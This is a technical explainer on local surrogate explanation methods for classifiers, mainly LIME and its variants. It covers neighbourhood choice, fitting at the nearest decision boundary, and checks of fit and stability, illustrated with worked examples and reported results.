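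MAPLE uses a tree ensemble to define closeness. A training example counts as near the instance if the trees often place both in the same leaf, and MAPLE fits a weighted linear model to these nearby examples. Two applicants can therefore be close even if they differ greatly in a feature that the trees never use. This keeps irrelevant features from widening the neighbourhood, but the analyst has to trust the trees to identify the relevant ones.

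CALIME generates new samples that follow causal relations between the features. For example, if years of employment depend on age, changing an applicant's age should also change the plausible range of years employed. *ABLE* notes that CALIME infers these relations from a reference dataset, which the analyst may not have. The causal model is another source of error, because a wrong relation can exclude realistic inputs.

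Other methods learn the shape with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The space of these compressed forms is called the latent space. According to *ABLE*, AutoLIME makes its changes in the latent space so that the reconstructed samples resemble the training data. ALIME, as Tan and colleagues describe it, adds noise to the instance and uses the latent space to measure each sample's distance from it. ALIME's autoencoder therefore affects only how much each sample counts, not which inputs the classifier receives. Both neighbourhoods depend on a second network that may have learned the data poorly, especially for unusual instances.

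Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping inputs by how the model behaves on them. Their method, R-LOCO, refits the model without a given feature and measures how much worse the prediction becomes for each observation. It then clusters observations with similar results and gives each one the average importance in its cluster. Two applicants whose inputs are far apart can therefore share a cluster, which no kernel based on distance would allow.

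A group can still contain inputs for which the model behaves in opposite ways. If the output is x2 when x1 is positive and -x2 when x1 is negative, the slope on x2 reverses between the two halves, but the squared loss from removing either feature is the same in both. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge this case and suggest adding signed differences to the clustering. R-LOCO also differs from LIME in that it measures how much the model relies on a feature to predict well, while LIME estimates whether raising the feature raises the score.

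### Letting the surrogate bend

The methods so far change the neighbourhood so that a linear surrogate fits it better. An analyst can instead keep a wider neighbourhood and use a nonlinear surrogate. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, do this with HF-LIME, which fits multivariate adaptive regression splines. These are built from hinge functions such as max(0, x - t), which is zero up to t and then rises linearly. A sum of hinges can give a feature different slopes below and above t, so it can approximate the parabola with a few straight pieces. Products of hinges can represent interactions between features.

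HF-LIME also draws its samples directly from a ball around the instance. It picks a random direction, then a distance chosen so that the samples follow the kernel. LEMON, an earlier method, samples in the same way but fits a linear model, so comparing LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME separates the effect of the sampling from that of the curved surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues measured the typical gap between the surrogate's output and the classifier's probability (the root mean squared error) on five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's and 65% lower than LIME's.

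| Data and classifier | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Wine, random forest | 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| Credit, neural network | 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.75√d | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |

The curved surrogate helped most with random forests, whose scores change in steps, and often much less with neural networks. In Shrestha and colleagues' results, HF-LIME did not have the lowest error in every setting, although they state that it did. The breast cancer row above is one of the exceptions.

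LIME's error of 0.985 in that row is suspicious, because a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5 on a probability. The test region is the likely cause. The default width is 4.24 with the 32 features listed for the breast cancer data, so a sampler that follows the kernel alone would spread each standardised feature over 4.24 standard deviations, far beyond almost all real patients. LIME's own samples stay within the range of the data, so this test requires its surrogate to extrapolate. Shrestha and colleagues say that the default width is too large to be truly local. The results at widths of 0.5 and below are therefore better evidence, and they still favour HF-LIME in most cases.

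The linear model's errors at different neighbourhood widths are not comparable. At a width of 0.1, the classifier's probability often barely changes across the neighbourhood, so even a constant prediction would have a small error.

A bent surrogate is also harder to reduce to one number per feature. HF-LIME treats the coefficient of each hinge as its contribution and combines the contributions that involve the same feature. But a straight line with slope 1 can be written as max(0, x - t) - max(0, t - x), plus a constant. If combining means adding, the coefficients 1 and -1 cancel, and a feature with a constant effect gets an importance of zero. Adding their absolute values would avoid this but lose the direction of the effect. An analyst who uses a bent surrogate should therefore report the slope on each side of every bend near the instance, although this makes the explanation longer than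 LIME's single weight per feature.

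## Fitting the linear model at the nearest decision boundary

The methods so far keep the neighbourhood on or near the instance, which works well for estimating the classifier's slopes there. It works less well for explaining a loan rejection, because few samples may fall near the part of the decision boundary that matters to the applicant. Several research groups therefore search for the boundary and fit the linear model there.

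### Why samples around the instance can miss the boundary

The problem is clearest for a classifier that returns only hard labels. Suppose its boundary is flat and lies at distance t from the instance, and the analyst draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the instance, with standard deviation s in every direction. Only movement along the boundary normal can change the label. With many samples, the least-squares slope in that direction is

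φ(t/s)/s,

where φ is the standard normal density, and the slope in every other direction is zero. The weights therefore point the right way, but they may rest on very few informative samples. The table uses t = 0.39, the distance from the instance (1, 2) to the boundary in the parabola example.

| Spread s | Samples across the boundary, of 5,000 | Slope along the normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 on average | 0.002 |
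| 0.2 | 128 | 0.30 |
| 0.39 | 793 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1,741 | 0.37 |

At a spread of 0.1, nearly four in five runs would contain no input from the other class, so all their weights would be zero. The slope is largest when s equals t, but the analyst does not know t before finding the boundary.

A wide spread causes a different problem if the boundary is curved. The fit then averages the normals along the boundary, and stretches with more samples count for more. For the parabola and the instance (1, 2), a spread of 0.39 gives weights in the ratio -2.69 to 1, close to the normal's ratio of -2.73 to 1 at the nearest boundary point. A spread of 1 gives -1.95 to 1, because some samples reach the other arm of the parabola, where the normal leans the opposite way.

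Laugel and colleagues showed the effect of wide sampling using the half-moons dataset, in which two classes form interlocking crescents. They trained a random forest on it and, for several instances, drew the line where LIME's surrogate predicts 0.5. The lines had similar slopes in different parts of the data, even though the direction of the forest's boundary varied. For one instance, the line sloped up where the nearest boundary sloped down. Narrowing the kernel only partly aligned the line with the local boundary. In their view, features that matter across the whole dataset hide those that matter only locally.

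LIME did better in another experiment on half-moons. In *EMAP*, Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues (2019) trained one neural network to imitate the classifier and a second to output, for any input, a small change that flips the imitation's label. They reversed the signs of these changes and compared them with LIME's weights for 2,000 points. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.936.

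The two results are compatible. A cosine of 0.936 corresponds to an angle of about 21 degrees, and an average can be high even when a minority of directions are badly wrong. Laugel and colleagues found that LIME did worst where the local boundary departs from the overall trend. When Chapman-Rounds and colleagues placed a small cluster of one class inside the other class's region, the average similarity fell to 0.688. LIME's weights in the cluster followed the general trend, so they did not reveal the cluster. EMAP's changes there were tiny, which at least showed that a boundary was close.

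### What the gradient and the normal tell a user

One line of calculus gives the exact position of the boundary point nearest to (1, 2). Every boundary point has the form (x, x²), so its squared distance from (1, 2) is (x - 1)² + (x² - 2)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

2x³ - 3x - 1 = (x + 1)(2x² - 2x - 1) = 0,

and the closest solution is x = (1 + √3)/2 = 1.366. The point is therefore (1.366, 1.866), where the normal is proportional to (-2.73, 1). The gradient at the instance is proportional to (-2, 1).

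A user learns from the gradient that a small rise in x1 lowers the log-odds twice as fast as an equal rise in x2 raises them. The normal gives the shortest path to the other class, which raises x1 by 0.366 and lowers x2 by 0.134. Following the gradient instead is only slightly longer for this instance, crossing the boundary after a distance of 0.392 rather than 0.390. For the instance (0, 2), following the gradient adds much more distance, as the first section showed.

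### Finding the boundary and fitting there

Laugel and colleagues search outwards from the instance. They use Growing Spheres, an algorithm that Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, and add a surrogate at the end:

1. Draw n points uniformly in a small ball of radius η around the instance and query the classifier.
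2. If any point has the other label, halve η and draw again, until the ball contains none.
3. Draw n points in the shell just outside the ball, then in the next shell, and so on until one has the other label.
4. Keep the closest such point.
5. Draw new samples uniformly in a ball around it, record their labels and fit the linear model.

(The printed pseudocode for Growing Spheres moves outwards before drawing its first shell, so it skips the layer from η to 2η. After a halving, that is the layer where the other class was found.)

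In the parabola example, a least-squares fit to many hard labels within 0.3 of the boundary point gives coefficients in the ratio -2.73 to 1, which matches the true normal to two decimals. Searching for the boundary takes most of the queries. On a news dataset, Laugel and colleagues set η to 0.001 and n to 10,000. With those settings, reaching a boundary 0.39 away takes about 390 shells and 3.9 million queries. Thicker shells need fewer queries but locate the boundary less precisely.

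Extra features make the search harder still, because few random directions lead towards the boundary. With 100 features, a flat boundary and 10,000 points per shell, the search would usually miss the boundary until the shells reached more than twice its true distance. If the boundary is curved, the surrogate may then describe the wrong part of it.

Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, avoid searching in every direction. Their method, DBA, needs the training data:

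1. Take the k training examples of the other class that are closest to the instance.
2. On the line from the instance to each example, query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat until the crossing is located.
3. Keep the crossing closest to the instance.
4. For each feature, make two copies of this boundary point, one with the feature raised by α and one with it lowered by α. Each sample is a random weighted average of all the copies.
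5. Label the samples and fit a logistic regression without a penalty.

The amount α is a multiple of the distance to the boundary point. DBA tries several multiples and keeps the fit for which moving along the weights reaches the boundary soonest.

Suppose one training example in the parabola data is (1.5, 1). The midpoint between it and the instance is (1.25, 1.5), where the log-odds are -0.25, so the crossing lies in the half nearer the instance. The midpoint of that half, (1.125, 1.75), has positive log-odds of 1.9. Further halvings settle near (1.24, 1.53), which is 0.53 from the instance. The nearest point on the boundary is only 0.39 away, but the search covers only lines towards real examples. Another example may give a closer crossing. Ten halvings locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length, so 1,000 examples take about 10,000 queries, regardless of the number of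 features.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues reject sampling in a ball because the number of samples needed to fill it densely grows exponentially with the number of features. This is a stronger argument against the outward search than against the fit, because a linear model has one weight per feature and does not need a dense sample.

*ABLE* starts from many points instead of one. It adds noise to the instance to create 150 neighbours, by default within a distance of 0.2. An adversarial attack, which searches for a small change that flips the label, then moves each neighbour across the boundary, and a second attack moves the result back. The two attacked points form a pair on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all 300 attacked points. With more than two classes, the second attack has to target the original class, or it might end in a third.

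ABLE can use four kinds of attack, but three of them need the classifier's gradients. Only HopSkipJump, which works from queries alone, suits a classifier whose workings are hidden.

US-LIME stays closer to LIME's procedure. Shrestha and colleagues describe it as filtering the samples in two steps to favour those near both the boundary and the instance. It relies on the classifier's confidence to identify these samples, and *ABLE* warns that poor confidence estimates may leave parts of the boundary with too few samples.

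### Searching in a latent space

Straight-line distance is a poor measure of similarity between photographs, because shifting an object slightly changes many pixels. Vlassopoulos and colleagues therefore run the search in the latent space of an autoencoder, the kind of compressing network described earlier. The user labels some images with attributes, such as "smiling", and a simple model learns to predict each attribute from the compressed vector. DBA then samples along the directions that change the attributes, and the surrogate has one weight per attribute.

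To test this against a known answer, they generated pictures of flowers and used two linear rules on petal length, sepal length and similar quantities to assign each picture to a class. A neural network learned the classes with 98.75% accuracy. Over 50 pictures, the surrogate's weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.925 with the better-matching rule, compared with 0.719 for a version of LIME that used the same latent space and attributes. Similarity with the nearest rule was lower, at 0.858 for the surrogate and 0.570 for the LIME version.

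The two methods did about equally well at finding a short route to the boundary on celebrity photographs, where the classes were smiling women and everyone else. Both also showed that the network responded to open mouths and to blur. Blur is a property of the whole image, like the sepia tint discussed earlier, so no explanation based on patches could have revealed it.

The approach fails if compressing and rebuilding an image changes its label. Among the flower test images, 74% kept their labels at first, and 90% did after the researchers adjusted how they selected the autoencoder. They explained only the images that kept their labels.

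### What each team measured

The published comparisons favour fitting at the boundary, but each team chose its own measure of success.

| Source | Where the samples lie | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Laugel and colleagues | In a ball around one boundary point | Agreement with the classifier's labels in a small ball around the instance |
| Vlassopoulos and colleagues | Around one boundary point, varied along each feature | Distance to the boundary when moving along the weights |
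| *ABLE* | In pairs across the boundary | R² on probabilities near the instance |
| Chapman-Rounds and colleagues | No samples for each instance, once the networks are trained | Similarity to LIME's weights |

Laugel and colleagues measured agreement by the AUC, the chance that the surrogate gives a random input of one class a higher score than a random input of the other. The boundary fit scored 0.85 on credit-card default data, compared with 0.67 for LIME and 0.70 for LIME with a narrower kernel. It scored 0.96 on the cancer data, 0.79 on news and 0.98 on tennis, each at least 0.09 above both versions of LIME. It scored 0.97 on half-moons, only 0.01 above LIME with the narrower kernel.

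The AUC is a suitable measure for a linear surrogate because it depends only on the direction of the weights. But it is defined only if the ball contains both classes. The radius was only 5% of the largest distance from the instance to the data, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius can be too small to reach the boundary. The scores therefore provide little evidence about confident predictions far from any boundary, where searching for the boundary should help most. They also come from the comparison with LIME's value ranges switched off, to which Sokol and colleagues objected.

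Vlassopoulos and colleagues measured how far an input has to move in the direction of the linear model's weights before its predicted label changes. DBA's distance was the shortest on all four standard tabular datasets. On heart-rhythm data with 279 features it was 1.03, compared with 2.92 for LIME, and for 9.9% of the patients, moving in LIME's direction never reached the boundary. On the abalone data the gap was small, 0.26 compared with 0.30. The comparison favours DBA because it chooses its sampling width to minimise this distance, while LIME kept its default kernel.

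For one heart-disease patient, DBA gave the number of major vessels a large positive weight for disease, while LIME gave it a large negative one. Either may be right, because LIME was approximating the probability around the patient and DBA was approximating the boundary. Such sharp conflicts may be uncommon, since the average distances over all patients were 1.18 and 1.30.

ABLE's experiments covered 18 neural networks, three for each of six datasets. The average R² was between 0.83 and 0.91 for its four variants and 0.50 for LIME. The best variant beat every competitor in 16 of the 18 cases. The HopSkipJump variant, which works without gradients, beat them all in 12. It took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME.

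These R² values are not directly comparable, because ABLE's surrogates were scored close to the instance, while each competing method was scored on samples drawn in its own way. LIME's samples cover a much wider region. In the parabola example, widening the region alone lowered R² from 0.97 to 0.64.

R² near the instance is also a poor test of whether a surrogate has found the boundary. A logistic surrogate with exactly the right boundary direction and a very steep slope would predict almost 1 everywhere within 0.2 of (1, 2), where the true probability averages about 0.96. Its R² would be negative, because always predicting that average would give smaller errors.

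ABLE's evidence on stability is easier to interpret. The researchers added a little noise to the instance and measured how much the top five features before and after overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. ABLE's variants averaged between 0.90 and 0.93, compared with 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for GLIME. So ABLE was somewhat more stable than LIME, but hardly more stable than GLIME, which does not search for the boundary.

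Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, conclude that explanations from surrogates with different objectives are generally not comparable. Laugel, who helped develop the boundary fit, co-wrote the paper. Before consulting any of these scores, an analyst should decide whether the user needs the classifier's local slope or a way to reach the other class.

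### Several boundaries and several distances

Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that nothing in the boundary fit determines how large the ball around the boundary point should be, and that one boundary point may not be enough when boundaries lie in several directions.

The second problem can be serious for an instance such as (0, 2), which has two equally close boundary points. The normals at these points are proportional to (-2.45, 1) and (2.45, 1). Which point an outward search returns depends on its random draws, so the sign of x1's weight can change from run to run. Pooling samples from around both points, as ABLE would if its attacks found both, gives x1 a weight of zero. That result is stable, but it hides the feature that matters most for crossing the boundary at either point. Reporting the two points separately would be more useful to an applicant, who needs to cross at only one of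 them.

For neural networks with accessible gradients, Wang and colleagues average the gradient along the line from the nearest boundary point to the instance, so that other boundaries along the way also affect the result. They tested this on 1,500 photographs by measuring how much the highlighted pixels overlapped a box drawn around the object. For a standard network, the normal at the nearest boundary scored 0.33, no better than the plain gradient, while the average along the line scored 0.38. They take this as a sign that a single boundary is not enough. However, explanations score higher on this test when they highlight the object, even though the classifier may be using the background.

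Which boundary point is nearest also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose changing x1 is twice as hard as changing x2, so distances in x1 count double. The nearest boundary point to (1, 2) then moves from (1.366, 1.866) to (1.26, 1.59). The shortest route to the boundary previously changed mostly x1, but now it raises x1 by 0.26 and lowers x2 by 0.41. The normal changes much less, from (-2.73, 1) to (-2.52, 1) in the original units. The weights from a boundary fit are therefore fairly robust here as a description of the boundary, but not as advice on what to change.

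Choosing a distance is harder when the data mix numerical and categorical features. For one person in a census dataset, EMAP proposed lowering the age by about six years and changing the marital status from married to widowed. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues ask which change is larger, and their answer depends on two penalties that they set by hand. Growing Spheres assumes that all features have the same range, and DBA for tables requires standardised features without strong correlations. LIME's kernel also needs a distance, so LIME has the same problem. The problem is more serious for a boundary fit, because the distance determines which part of the boundary the surrogate describes.

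### Boundary points with no data behind them

The nearest input with the other label may be one that could never occur. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained a forest of only three trees on the half-moons dataset. The forest classified 98% of the test data correctly, but near one instance it assigned a small square region to the other class, even though the region contained no training examples of that class. A search for the nearest boundary could stop at the edge of this region, and the surrogate would then describe an artifact of training.

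They call such a point justified if a continuous path leads from it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the boundary. Since they can't query every point on a path, they sample the area densely and link points of that class that lie close together. If no chain of links reaches a training example, they count the point as unjustified. They report a high risk of finding unjustified points on several datasets.

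One reply is that the pocket is part of the classifier. The paper on Growing Spheres states that it aims to give insight into the classifier rather than reality, even if the generated inputs are absurd. That aim is reasonable for a developer looking for faults, but a rejected applicant cannot use advice based on an applicant who could not exist.

DBA reduces the risk by searching only towards real examples, but some risk remains because the line to a real example can pass through a pocket, and the bisection may settle on the pocket's edge. Before trusting the weights, an analyst with training data can query some points between the boundary point and the real example. If the label changes back, the boundary point may belong to a pocket.

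### What a fit to labels leaves out

A surrogate fitted to hard labels does not reflect the classifier's confidence. The classifier gives (1.2, 1.93) a probability of 0.88 and (1, 2) a probability of 0.98, yet both have the same nearest boundary point, so a fit there would give them the same weights. The overall size of the weights does not show confidence either. With two features and a flat boundary, a least-squares fit to labels in a ball of radius r has a slope of 0.85/r, regardless of the classifier's scores. In an unpenalised logistic regression, the weights can grow without limit when a straight line separates the labels perfectly. Only the ratios between weights are informative, so the explanation should at least include the distance to the boundary.

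Vlassopoulos and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because training usually aims at correct labels, which often leaves the probabilities unreliable. They add that someone refused a mortgage may not care whether a better credit score would have lowered their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would care what could have changed the decision. The argument applies when the decision is the only output that affects the person. If a lender also uses the probability to set the interest rate, an applicant far from the boundary still has reason to ask about the slope.

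The nearest boundary also depends on the lender's threshold. If the lender accepts only applicants with a probability of at least 0.8, the boundary moves up to x2 = x1² + 0.35, and its distance from (1, 2) falls from 0.39 to 0.27. A search based on the usual threshold of 0.5 would then explain a decision that the lender does not make.

An analyst who can see the classifier's scores can also use them to fit the linear model at the boundary. Fitting the log-odds instead of the labels in a ball around (1.366, 1.866) gives weights of (-10.9, 4). The weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary, and its length shows how fast the log-odds change as an applicant crosses.

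## Checking whether the explanation fits and repeats

A regression always returns weights, but they can mislead for two reasons. The first is sampling error, which means that another random sample would have given different weights. The second is misfit, which means that the classifier's scores aren't linear in the neighbourhood, so no set of weights can reproduce them. More queries reduce sampling error but not misfit.

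The parabola example shows the difference. If we draw both features from normal distributions centred on the instance (1, 2) with standard deviation 1, weight the samples equally, and fit the log-odds, the slopes tend to -8 and 4 as the number of samples grows, but the surrogate still misses the curved term.

| Samples | Standard error, slope on x1 | Standard error, slope on x2 | Limiting R² |
|---|---|---|---|
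| 100 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 500,000 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.71 |

A hundred times as many queries make the slopes ten times as precise, but R² stays at 0.71. (The slopes also equal the gradient exactly, so a mediocre fit doesn't prove that the weights are wrong as slopes.)

The convergence theorems for LIME deal only with sampling error. Those by Tan and colleagues and by Garreau and Mardaoui bound the distance between the fitted weights and the values they approach as the number of samples grows, but not the distance between the linear model with those limiting weights and the classifier. Tan and colleagues' guarantee, which is for on/off units, requires four times as many samples to halve the error and more than 16 times as many for each extra unit.

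### Fit on the sample, on fresh samples and on real neighbours

Weighted R² on the perturbation sample is the easiest check, because the library has already computed it. However, it overstates how well the surrogate matches the classifier when samples are scarce. With 20 equally weighted samples and 10 features, even scores assigned at random give an average R² of 10/19, or 0.53. With 5,000 samples, the average falls to 0.002. A narrow kernel can cause the same problem even with thousands of queries, because it can leave a small effective sample size.

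Fresh samples correct this overestimate of fit. The analyst draws a second sample from the same neighbourhood, queries the classifier and computes R² using the weights fitted to the first sample. For the random scores, this R² would usually be negative. To compare two explanation methods, the analyst should test both on the same fresh sample, much as Laugel and colleagues tested every surrogate in a ball of the same size.

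A fresh sample still comes from the analyst's sampling rule, so testing on it can't show that the rule produces unrealistic inputs. To check that, the analyst needs to test the surrogate on real rows near the instance. Suppose the score is x1 - x2 + x1x2, the instance is at the origin, and the two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. If the software samples the features independently and fits the surrogate without a kernel, the slopes tend to 1 and -1 and R² is 0.67. In the real data, x1 and x2 are usually close together, so their difference hardly varies and the product accounts for most of the variation in the score. The same surrogate has an R² of -0.30 on the real data, which is worse than always predicting the average. This check needs access to real data, and with many features there may be few rows close enough to use.

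R² also depends on how much the scores vary. If all the probabilities in a neighbourhood lie between 0.990 and 0.999, errors of 0.002 can produce a low R² even though they are too small to matter. The analyst should therefore also report the typical error, in the units of the score, and the difference between the surrogate's and the classifier's scores at the instance being explained. In the "not good" example, that difference was 0.39 even though R² was above 0.99.

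### Repeating the explanation with new seeds

The analyst can estimate sampling error by explaining the same instance several times, changing only the random seed. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) summarises such runs with two indices that range from 0 to 100.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features. It is the percentage of an explanation's features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. If three runs select {age, income, debt}, {age, income, job} and {age, debt, job}, each pair shares two of three features, so the VSI is 67. Picking seven features out of 20 at random would give about 35, so a VSI of 50 would be poor for explanations of that length. If the explanation includes every feature, the VSI is always 100.

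The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the weights. In each run that selects a feature, it puts a 95% confidence interval around that feature's weight. It then counts the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap and averages this share over the features. (The printed formula for overlap has a union sign where it needs an intersection.)

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a lenient test. Correct 95% intervals from two equally precise runs overlap more than 99% of the time, although Visani and colleagues describe the test as having a 5% error rate. This is true however few samples each run uses, because imprecise weights have wide intervals. An explanation can therefore have a CSI close to 100 even when its weights are too imprecise to rely on.

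The formula for the intervals causes the opposite problem when the kernel is narrow. It treats misfit as random noise and counts every drawn sample in full, however small its kernel weight. In the parabola example with samples from the data distribution and ν = 0.25, the 5,000 samples have an effective sample size of 58. The intervals for x1 are then about six times too narrow, and about two-thirds of pairs of them would not overlap. The CSI does give a warning here, but its value is a poor measure of the size of the error. The standard deviation of each weight across runs and the number of runs in which its sign changes are easier to interpret.

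Visani and colleagues tested the indices on boosted trees that predict whether loan applicants will repay, using 20 features from data pooled across Italian lenders. They explained the prediction for one good payer ten times, with seven features per explanation. Stability was high with one combination of kernel width and ridge penalty and low with a badly chosen one. Each set of ten runs took less than 12 seconds on a laptop, so computing time is a weak reason to skip the check on tabular data. They also warn that repeatable explanations may still match the model poorly.

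### Deciding how many samples to draw

Repeated runs reveal instability but not how many more samples would cure it. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, estimate that number while LIME selects its features. At each step, the lasso usually adds the feature most correlated with the error that remains. S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would probably win again in a new sample. If c1 and c2 are the estimated correlations of the top two candidates, it requires

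c1 - c2 > Z √(2V/n),

where n is the number of samples, V is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, and Z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor 2 is there because both the present run and the imagined repeat have sampling error.

If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples would make it significant. For example, if n is 1,000 and the gap is 0.8 times √(2V/n), the new sample size is 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or about 4,200. S-LIME then draws the extra samples and restarts the selection. Two features with exactly equal effects would keep it running forever, so the user sets a maximum sample size.

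Zhou and colleagues measured stability as the number of features that two explanations share, divided by the number of distinct features in the two combined. For a random forest trained on breast cancer data, the stability of the top five features was 0.59 over 20 runs of LIME and 0.85 over 20 runs of S-LIME. Either of two features with nearly equal effects could rank fifth.

The gain was larger for a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, which gives LIME 600 features. For two patients, LIME's top-five lists scored 0.26 and 0.18, while S-LIME's scored 1.0 and 0.78. A score of 0.25 means that two lists of five share only two features. But LIME used 1,000 samples and S-LIME could use up to 100,000, so much of the improvement may come from the extra samples. Zhou and colleagues caution that a linear model with a few features may not suit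 such a network, a problem S-LIME cannot detect because it controls only sampling error.

*S-LIME* makes a yes-or-no decision about each feature's place in the list. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) instead proposes Bayesian versions of LIME (BayesLIME) and of a related method, KernelSHAP. They attach a credible interval to each weight, a range that contains the weight with a stated probability, such as 95%. They also estimate how many samples are needed. If the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.30, the weight's sign is fairly certain but its size is not.

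An interval for a linear weight can become very narrow even when the weight describes the classifier badly. For example, with enough queries, the linear feature whose weight vanished with five value ranges would have a tiny interval around zero.

### Moving the instance slightly

Besides rerunning the explanation of one instance with a new seed, you can explain nearby instances and compare the results. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, do this with real data by computing the cosine similarity between the explanation of each test instance and those of its two nearest neighbours. They call the average "regularity". LIME with a linear surrogate scored between 0.65 and 0.98 on their eight datasets.

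A correct explanation doesn't have to reach any particular similarity score, because the classifier's behaviour may differ between neighbouring points. In the parabola example, the gradient is (-8, 4) at (1, 2) and (0, 4) at (0, 2), so even explanations that matched the slopes exactly would have a similarity of only 0.45. Conversely, LIME's default treatment of tables would pass this check for any two instances in the same value ranges, because it ignores their exact values. When the weights change sharply between two neighbours, the analyst can alter one feature at a time at both points and see whether the classifier responds differently.

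Cosine similarity can also hide a change that matters. The weights (10, 0.5) and (10, -0.5) have a similarity of 0.995, but a person who asks whether the second feature raises or lowers the prediction would get opposite answers.

### Testing on models with known answers

Because the classifier is opaque, none of these checks compares the explanation with a known correct answer. An analyst can make that comparison by running the same software on a model simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with product reviews of books and DVDs. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most 10 words for any review, then had each explanation method select 10 words. With 15,000 samples per explanation, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the models used, for both kinds of model and both datasets. The gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues recovered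 far fewer.

This was useful early evidence that LIME could find the relevant features among many irrelevant ones, but the test was easy. The models used the presence of words, which is also LIME's interpretable representation. The logistic regression was linear in the log-odds, so it suited a linear surrogate. The explanation could include every relevant word, and wrong words in any remaining places did not lower recall. Recall also doesn't measure whether the weights have the right signs or sizes. In the "not good" example, an explanation with two words has perfect recall at every kernel width, even though the weight of "good" changes from positive to negative.

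A harder test uses a formula with known slopes. Zhou and colleagues explained

10 sin(πx1x2) + 20(x3 - 0.05)² + 5.2x4 + 5x5

at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where x1 and x2 have nearly equal slopes. S-LIME selected features in the same order in all 20 runs. Zhou and colleagues give the expected order as x3, x1, x2, x4, x5, but the slope is 10.9 for x1 and 11.3 for x2, so by slope x2 should come before x1. Their stability scores show only that the runs agreed, and would have been just as high if every run had put the two features in the wrong order.

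### Stable explanations that fit badly

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos provide the clearest evidence that explanations can repeat across samples without fitting the model they explain. They trained neural networks with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets and explained the networks' outputs with different surrogates, including a linear model and a neural decision tree, which replaces a decision tree's sharp splits with smooth ones and adjusts them to the network's outputs. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated random samples, and fidelity as the unweighted R² on altered inputs around each instance.

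| Dataset | Linear: stability | Linear: fidelity | Neural tree: stability | Neural tree: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 0.577 |
| California Housing | 0.999 | 0.297 | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Wine | 0.999 | 0.321 | 0.998 | 0.518 |
| Ames Housing | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.990 | 0.713 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.886 | 0.998 | 0.920 |

On California Housing, the linear explanations were almost identical from run to run but accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the network's outputs. That network predicts house prices, but the same pattern appears on Wine and Digits, which are classification tasks. Across all eight datasets, linear LIME's stability was at least 0.98 while its fidelity ranged from 0.24 to 0.89, so its stability gave almost no indication of how well it fit.

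LIME fits its surrogate with kernel weights, but this R² counts distant samples as much as close ones, so the fit very near the instance may be better than 0.297. Even so, stability was high despite the low R², so checking stability alone would have missed the problem. DLIME, which draws no random samples, is a clearer example. Its stability was 1.000 on every dataset, but its fidelity on California Housing was 0.260.

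The weighted R² also misses some problems, as Patel (2026) found with census data in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Then, without changing the forest, Patel rounded each age to the midpoint of a band before passing it to the forest. Patel tried three, five and ten bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. Patel used LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people with exact and rounded ages, using 5,000 samples, all 12 features and five seeds, and switched off LIME's own grouping of values into ranges.

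With exact ages, the median R² was 0.545, and 20.3% of explanations had an R² below 0.5. Grouping age into three bands of equal width changed its weight by a median of 0.0073, about three times the change caused by a new seed. But the median R² only fell to 0.544, and it stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 under every form of rounding. LIME fits a new surrogate each time, and R² compares that surrogate with the function it was fitted to. Two different explanations can therefore fit two different functions equally well, especially if the functions differ in how they treat only one of 12 features.

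Patel's comparison with a new seed is worth copying. In four of the six rounding conditions, the weight of age changed no more than it did when Patel reran LIME on exact ages with a new seed. Without that baseline, an analyst could have attributed all six changes to rounding. The study covers one forest, one dataset and one feature, so its numbers may not apply to other settings, but the baseline takes only a few extra runs in any setting.

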